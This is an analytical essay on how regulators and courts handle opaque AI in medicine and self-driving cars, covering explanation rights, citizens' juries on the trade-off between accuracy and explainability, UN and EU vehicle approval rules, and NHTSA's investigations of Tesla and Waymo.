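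European law already lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without a notified body's assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. But the hospital has to document the device, publish a declaration and review how the device performs, and it may not pass the device on to another institution. An American framework could use similar limits, but it should also require someone outside the development team to check the results. The first hospital's knowledge of its own patients no longer offers much protection once a second hospital adopts the model.

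According to MedTech Dive, Gottlieb had earlier argued that FDA rules led record vendors to leave analytical tools out of their products. UC San Diego instead says that record vendors can introduce AI with minimal oversight, while start-ups have to go through device review. Epic's first score spread without FDA authorisation, which fits UC San Diego's account better. Both could be right about different tools, since a vendor may drop a product that would clearly need review but release one that may not need it.

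UC Health, the University of California's hospital group, proposed regulatory sandboxes in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A regulatory sandbox lets an organisation try a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. A sandbox would suit a hospital-built model if patients' outcomes decided whether the trial continued.

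### What doctors ask for and what they use

William Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians and found that 88% preferred explainable AI to AI that gives no explanation. They did not ask whether the physicians would accept lower accuracy in return, so the result shows only that doctors would like explanations if these did not reduce accuracy.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has made this preference its policy. In June 2025, its delegates voted for measures to ensure that medical AI is explainable and validated, according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (2025). Under the policy, a tool should give explanations that a doctor can find, interpret and act on, and an independent body, not the developer, should judge whether it does. The AMA also says that a company's wish to protect its intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an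 explanation, and that explainability does not replace evidence such as randomised trials.

The demand for an independent body is the most useful part of the policy, because a vendor can attach a heat map to any system's output. But the definition does not clearly require an explanation to reflect how the system reached its decision, so the independent body would have to add that test.

The policy is not binding, and about two-thirds of doctors already use AI at work, according to an AMA figure cited by The Regulatory Review. This is limited evidence that they accept unexplained decisions. In the AMA's survey for 2024, the most common uses were paperwork, such as visit notes and discharge instructions, and only about one doctor in eight used AI to help with diagnosis. A doctor can read a draft note and correct it, so it hardly matters why the software chose those words. *Clinical Domain*,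 a textbook chapter, reports that three-quarters of American health systems now use at least one AI application, up from 59% a year before, but the same caution applies to that figure.

Duke University's hospital is a better test because its deep-learning sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, did not tell staff why a patient was at risk. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how people used it and published their account in 2020. Specialist nurses watched the scores and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. Before calling, a nurse would check the patient's chart for signs that supported the warning. The doctor therefore heard medical reasons for treating the patient, but the nurse had put them together, and they might have had nothing to do with the model's calculation.

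Duke's doctors accepted an opaque tool, but a nurse they worked with had checked each warning first. Hospitals that copy the software without paying for nurses to check its warnings shouldn't expect the same acceptance.

The AMA's position on autonomous systems is less consistent than its position on explanations. In June 2026 it adopted further AI policies, which state that AI should assist doctors and not decide by itself (Physicians Practice, 2026). But the AMA also runs the code system that American providers use for billing, which has had a code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021. It has now proposed a wider set of codes for results that an algorithm produces without a doctor's involvement, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Hospitals are more likely to use an autonomous system if they can charge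 for it, although a billing code is not an endorsement. Nursing organisations oppose the proposal, partly because bedside nurses still cannot bill separately for their own work.

### When accuracy and explanation conflict

Most surveys of the public have the same weakness as the survey of physicians, because they ask whether people want explanations without mentioning that getting them might mean accepting less accuracy. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues put this trade-off to two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. They spent five days hearing from experts, questioning them and discussing four uses of AI, then voted in secret for one of three systems.

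The table gives the number of the 36 jurors who chose each system.

| | Diagnosing stroke | Matching kidneys | Recruiting staff | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached it. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. The comparison suits a patient who gets the kidney better than one who is passed over and wants to know why. Another juror worried about patients who are passed over, because a system trained on past transplants has little information about people who were too ill to receive one.

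In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects or challenge a biased decision. Some also doubted that a computer could predict reoffending at all, so they cared less about the promise of greater accuracy. Jurors chose accuracy when they thought there was a right answer and the person affected mainly needed that answer, which was not always the case when the stakes were high.

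The juries were small, and differences in the evidence may have influenced the votes. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to patients, including someone waiting for a kidney, but in the other scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the systems. Hearing from a rejected job applicant or a defendant might have changed some jurors' minds.

Larger experiments support the juries on the main point. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated the importance of explanations in 20 uses of AI. They rated explanations about equally important whether the system made the decision or only recommended one. Representative samples from each country confirmed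 that people valued explanations more when the stakes were higher or the system was distributing something scarce. A further experiment varied stakes and scarcity separately, for instance by changing how many vaccines were available, and both mattered.

The researchers also asked 261 people about systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time, and explanations became only slightly less important to them as accuracy rose. But in two other studies, people had to set a slider between a perfectly accurate system with no explanation and a fully explained system with no accuracy, and on average they set it closer to accuracy. They set it closer still when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had most wanted explanations.

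The preference for accuracy was real but modest. In the larger slider study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned the other way. Stakes and scarcity had tiny effects in that study, where each person saw only one combination of the two. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

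In a 2021 Danish survey that complicates the result, Thomas Ploug and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to choose between descriptions of hospital AI that differed in several ways. Whether a doctor kept responsibility for the final decision influenced their choices most, followed by whether the system could explain itself and whether someone had tested it for discrimination. This ranking depends on the options people saw, so a bigger gap in performance might have mattered more. But the survey suggests that people who accept an unexplained result may still object if no doctor is responsible for it.

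More recent discussions fit this. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts that raised concerns about AI in healthcare. Nearly 32% were about human oversight and almost 30% about safety, but fewer than 9% about explanations. The posts came from medical forums used by professionals as well as patients, and people who post online are not a representative sample.

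Participants in all the experiments were told how accurate each system was, which a patient in a real hospital seldom knows. The results also don't support using a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. It is fairly clear that the public would prefer the interpretable model in that case, since people valued explanations at every level of accuracy they were asked about.

### What a patient can demand

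A patient has no general right to know that software helped to read her scan. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know. British courts require them to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Under any of these tests, a radiologist who examines the scan herself probably does not have to mention the software, just as she would not mention the make of the scanner. The case for telling the patient is much stronger when no doctor looks at the image, or when the hospital knows the system does badly on patients like her.

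Some American states have added disclosure rules. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their diagnosis or treatment. California requires messages about a patient's health to disclose that generative AI wrote them and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither rule entitles patients to the reasons for an output. Disclosure is still useful because patients who know that AI was used can ask for a second opinion, although they may have to pay for it.

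An insurer's refusal to cover a treatment is different, because the patient needs to know the reason in order to appeal. The AMA's 2026 policy calls for insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind such refusals, and the AMA also wants regular audits of the software.

European data protection law goes further, but mainly for decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When they rely on health data, they generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles the patient to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

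Van der Veer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that lawmakers had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 15 contains one. In the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn which of her data had been used and how, in terms she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data authority has to weigh the person's interest in the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

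The judgment could apply to an autonomous retinal test that determines whether a patient sees a specialist. It might also apply to a risk score that staff almost always follow, because the court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision when others rely on it heavily. It probably does not apply to a scan that a radiologist actually reviews.

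The kind of explanation the court suggested is easier to give for a risk score than for an image. A hospital could tell a patient that she would not have been flagged if her blood pressure had been lower, but it has no comparable way to explain a result based on the millions of pixels in a photograph of her retina. The court also required an account of the method "actually" applied, so a plausible heat map that does not reflect the network's calculation may fall short. No court has yet ruled on what a hospital must do if it cannot give a faithful explanation.

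Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. If such a decision significantly harms someone, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could comply by giving the system's score, what else the doctor considered and why she acted, even if no one can explain how the system produced the score.

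But Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. These include emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. An AI medical device that reads scans is high-risk for a different reason, so a patient whose cancer it missed would usually have no claim under Article 86. Patients probably cannot use the right until the rules for the listed uses take effect in December 2027.

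## How vehicle regulators decide

Pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk from automated cars, so a regulator has to accept it on their behalf. Some regulators examine an automated car before it goes on sale and others wait for signs of a fault, but both can decide without knowing why the software made a particular manoeuvre.

### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. It submits documents and sample vehicles to a national authority, which tests the vehicles or appoints a laboratory to do so. Under a UN agreement of 1958, other countries that apply the same rule accept the approval without repeating the tests.

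American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which specify how parts such as brakes and airbags must perform. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates complaints and can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. In its crash-reporting order, NHTSA treats automated driving systems as vehicle equipment, so the same duties apply to them. But no federal standard covers how well such a system drives, and a company can sell a car with ordinary controls without any federal body examining its driving software. States decide whether the car may operate without a driver.

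Type approval has traditionally relied on tests with a clear pass mark. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver looks away, has one for a vehicle that cuts in. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever

t > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where t is the number of seconds until the two would collide and v is the difference in their speeds in metres per second. The first term is the time the car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for its reaction. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it has to cope with a gap of about 12 metres.

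An examiner can run this test on a black box as easily as on any other system. But a city street presents far more situations than anyone could write formulas for, and a developer who knows the tests can train a network to pass them. Regulators of driverless cars have therefore begun to judge the manufacturer's whole case for safety.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first worldwide rules for systems that do all the driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice, on identical sets of rules under two international agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law, and it is the version that matters in the United States, Canada and China. UN Regulation No. 185 leads to type approvals that other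 countries recognise. That regulation covers buses and trucks as well as cars, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

News reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to in about a month, but a UNECE official told AFP January 2027. The later date is correct for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

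The global technical regulation has no single starting date for companies. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote established the regulation, and each country must now either begin to adopt some or all of it or explain in writing why it cannot. Canada, for example, will have to develop its own rules within the next few years, according to Vorano's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

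An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The UNECE rules set no single pass mark for this, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

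A safety case might include the claim that the car avoids pedestrians on unlit roads at up to 40 mph. The company would divide this into narrower claims, for example that the sensors detect a person in dark clothes early enough and that the planner then gives way. If engineers had written the planner's rules by hand, they could support the second claim by reviewing those rules. If the planner is a trained network, they can offer little evidence except test results, so the strength of the claim depends on how good the tests are.

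The manufacturer also needs an auditable safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tells authorities to check whether the company's safety policy covers the general risks, assigns responsibility and gives evidence of commitment to safety. Such an audit could have caught some of what went wrong at Uber before the Tempe crash, such as the decision to put one operator in each car and rarely check on them. It could not show whether the network itself was good, because a well-run company can still train a network that relies on a shortcut.

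Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations, but a simulator that shows rain without the glare from a wet road provides no evidence about glare. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, which GlobalAutoRegs also records, would therefore require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limitations. The authority can run its own tests to check the manufacturer's results.

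The manufacturer must keep measuring the system's performance after release and report safety problems. The car must also store data about safety-related events. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Tempe crash, this would have covered the whole period from when Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The images would show what was visible to the cameras, but not how the network interpreted it. The draft guidance would also let investigators retrieve the stored data through a publicly documented interface, without depending on the manufacturer's own tools.

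Neither NHTSA's outline nor GlobalAutoRegs' summaries include a duty to explain an individual driving decision. Manufacturers have to explain other things, such as how the system responds when a part fails. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick describes the rules as technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A duty to give reasons for each manoeuvre would be hard to reconcile with that neutrality, because an end-to-end system could not meet it.

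### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The rules don't specify how quickly this imaginary driver reacts or how often she crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the standard as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they have applied it. A company may compare its system with a model of a human driver or with a list of good driving behaviour, and the draft guidance doesn't rank one above the other.

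Regulation 157 comes with one such model. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 50 km/h, the driver would travel 16 metres before braking and another 13 before stopping, and so would hit a child who ran into the road 25 metres ahead. If a manufacturer used this driver as the benchmark, a car that also hit the child would have done no worse than the benchmark, even if its sensors and brakes could have prevented the collision. With a benchmark based on good behaviour, a regulator might instead consider whether the car should have slowed down earlier because children were playing on the pavement.

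American carmakers and consumer advocates have both complained that the standard is vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants requirements that someone can assess and verify, and told NHTSA it was concerned about the comparison with a human driver. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts judging the system as a driver but wants standards that NHTSA can enforce. The vagueness matters more in the United States than in Europe, where an authority reads the safety case before approving the car. Under American self-certification, the company would write the safety case and also decide whether it was good enough, unless NHTSA demanded to see it.

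Many of the practical details are still undecided. A workshop on applying the rules first met in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists monitoring, data storage, the safety case and software updates among the subjects for further work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

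### Europe's answer to opacity

The European Union already had its own rules under Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022. The regulation allows type approval for fully automated vehicles that work within a set area or travel between fixed points, and for cars that park themselves. It specifies which traffic scenarios manufacturers must consider, how authorities should judge simulation results and what data companies must report once the vehicles are in use. The initial limit was 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

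The regulation suggests a target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. A fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, by the same calculation RAND used for miles. A thousand vehicles working ten hours a day would take about eight years to reach that total. An authority therefore cannot confirm before approval that a system meets the target, and has to rely on indirect evidence.

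In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses the regulation as a response to opacity. He starts from the three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in 2016: companies keep their methods secret, most people lack the training to understand them, and machine learning does not work the way people reason. Eriksson adds a fourth kind, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open environment. For example, two cautious cars might block a junction by each waiting for the other, although an engineer who examined either car alone would find nothing wrong.

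He identifies three changes in how regulators work. They restrict vehicles to an operational design domain, which reduces the number of untested situations. They test how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios, so they don't have to inspect each component's mechanism. They also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after release to find what earlier checks missed.

The domain matters because scenario tests are only informative about conditions that resemble them. If a shuttle runs on one route at 30 km/h, an authority can test most of the junctions the shuttle will meet. The same tests would cover a tiny part of what a private car meets in a year. The European Commission (2025) published guidance on how authorities should define the domain and run their own tests. The vehicle still has to be able to detect the domain's boundary, as Waymo's encounter with deep water showed.

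Eriksson objects that approval never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles reach the market, and the public become subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory" without being asked to take part. In a drug trial, an ethics committee would have to approve the plan, and participants could withdraw.

The best reply is that no laboratory could have resolved this uncertainty. If regulators had to know the death rate from driverless cars before allowing them on the road, they could never allow them, and people would keep dying in crashes the cars might have prevented. Doctors also learn about a drug's rarest side effects only after it is approved. On this view, a city with driverless cars is part of an experiment regardless of the law, and regulators can only choose how carefully to run it.

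The reply justifies some experiments, but not every one a company might want to run. A careful medical trial starts small, has rules for stopping early and publishes its results whether or not they are favourable. Regulators can impose all of these conditions on vehicle trials without every cyclist's consent. The original limit of 1,500 vehicles was one way to start small. Reporting to the authority helps with another condition, but a report that only the authority sees does little for the people taking the risk.

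### British principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach but sets a more demanding goal. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, which requires that the car can travel safely and lawfully without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, not the person in the car, takes responsibility for how it drives. Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles after consulting road users, businesses and road safety groups.

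The Act gives those principles two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. A fleet whose cars drove well could achieve the first aim but not the second if they added a lot of miles without passengers.

The government can require a company to hand over information, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The company can't hand over reasons it doesn't have, but it could no longer hide test results that showed a weakness. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Their findings could help every company, because another network trained on similar roads may have the same fault.

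In June 2025 the government said it would allow small trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme. One of the companies planning a trial in London was Wayve, which builds end-to-end systems. These systems will soon be a hard case for the Act.

### American policy and investigations

In April 2025 the US Department of Transportation announced that it would remove barriers to automated vehicles but still require companies to report crashes. NHTSA's order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without the 30-second window, the statistics would omit crashes in which the system handed back control a second before impact.

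The recording duties are weaker. Federal rules do not require a car to have a crash recorder. If it has one, they specify what the recorder must store, mainly facts such as speed and braking. A 2024 amendment lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. An investigator could use the longer recording to tell when the car began to brake, but not whether its software had detected anyone.

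Companies that want to leave out the steering wheel and pedals have had to ask for exemptions from standards that assume a human driver. An exemption normally covers no more than 2,500 cars a year. Federal officials have therefore paid closer attention to whether a driverless car has a brake pedal than to whether its software brakes at the right time. The United States backed the UN rules in June, but the vote creates no requirements for American companies unless NHTSA writes its own rules.

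NHTSA can order a recall without knowing what causes a defect. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about failing wheels on General Motors trucks, that the government could prove a defect from the number of failures alone, without identifying the engineering cause. If cars that use the same trained network keep running red lights, NHTSA can therefore demand a repair even if neither it nor the manufacturer can explain the behaviour.

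But the agency usually has to wait for failures to accumulate. It also has to decide whether a repair worked, which is harder when nobody found the cause. Its investigations of Waymo's school bus incidents and the freeway recalls show that a fault, or one that looks the same, can return after the company updates every car.

### Tesla's supervised system under both approaches

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has been through both kinds of regulation. Since early 2024, Tesla has said that a trained network has replaced most of the hand-written code that controlled the car's driving. Tesla released this software to American customers without prior approval. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes.

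Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the agency that it had dealt with the problem there. The car may still mishandle similar traffic lights elsewhere. Like the FDA's reports of device failures, the 58 reports do not provide an error rate.

In the Netherlands, Tesla had to satisfy the vehicle authority, RDW, before customers could use its driver-assistance system. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed, and under it the driver remains responsible. Some of the system's functions fell outside the existing rules, so Tesla also needed an exemption for new technology under EU law. A manufacturer applies for this exemption through one member state's authority and must present test results showing that its vehicle is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require. The authority may then grant provisional approval for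 its own country, which other member states can choose to accept. Approval for the whole EU requires a decision by the European Commission, with a vote by member states.

RDW said it had tested the system for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. Tesla had also reported driving it more than a million kilometres in 17 European countries. That distance is enough to reveal common mistakes, but RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than 400 times as far, without a single death, to show that it was safer than American drivers. Professional test drivers may also supervise a car more attentively than an owner who has used the system for six months.

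Tesla and RDW had disagreed in public before the approval. In November 2025 Tesla announced that RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026. RDW replied that Tesla was only expected to show by then that the system met the requirements. Tesla also argued that some European rules were outdated and that following them would make its system less safe. This may be true of a particular rule, but a regulator cannot take the company's word for it. An exemption at least requires the company to supply evidence.

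The approval depends heavily on the driver, so good results may come from a good network or from attentive drivers. UNECE's rule lists over-reliance as a risk that grows as the system improves. RDW later approved stricter driver monitoring, which is a sensible response but suggests that the original arrangements could have been better.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the rest of RDW's evidence, because type-approval files are normally confidential. When the FDA authorised the IDx-DR eye test, it published how many patients the software got right and wrong, so anyone can work out how often a referral would be correct in an ordinary clinic. RDW could publish similar figures for Tesla, such as how often test drivers had to intervene on each type of road, without revealing anything about the network's design.

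### How the task differs from medicine

Medical regulators can ask for a randomised trial, though they often accept weaker evidence. Such trials are rare for driverless cars because serious crashes are too uncommon to study in a trial of reasonable size, and a city can't randomly assign pedestrians to streets with or without the cars.

Software updates are an exception because a company controls which cars receive them. It could update a random half of its fleet and run both halves on the same streets. Suppose each half normally has 8 injury crashes a month, and a faulty update raises the number to 16 in the updated half. If the two versions were equally safe, the updated half would still have at least 16 of the 24 crashes by chance in about one month in 13. So the company might need several months to be sure, and meanwhile the worse version would be injuring people. It could learn faster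 from sudden braking or near misses, which are much more common, provided that these predict crashes.

A faulty software update can do harm quickly because it can reach every car within days, whereas a doctor's bad habit spreads slowly and her colleagues may notice it. Updates can also deliver repairs quickly. In 2023 Tesla could correct more than 360,000 recalled cars without asking their owners to visit a garage.

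Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot simply let an approved car keep learning as it drives. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that engineers must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. It is still unsettled how large a change should require the manufacturer to return to the approval authority, since it is hard to show that a change to an opaque network is small.

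If regulators reviewed every update in full, they would delay updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce them. They could instead use change control plans, as the FDA does, with separate pass marks for school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, where Waymo has already had to recall its software. Regulators should keep some of the test scenarios secret so that nobody can train the driving software to pass them.
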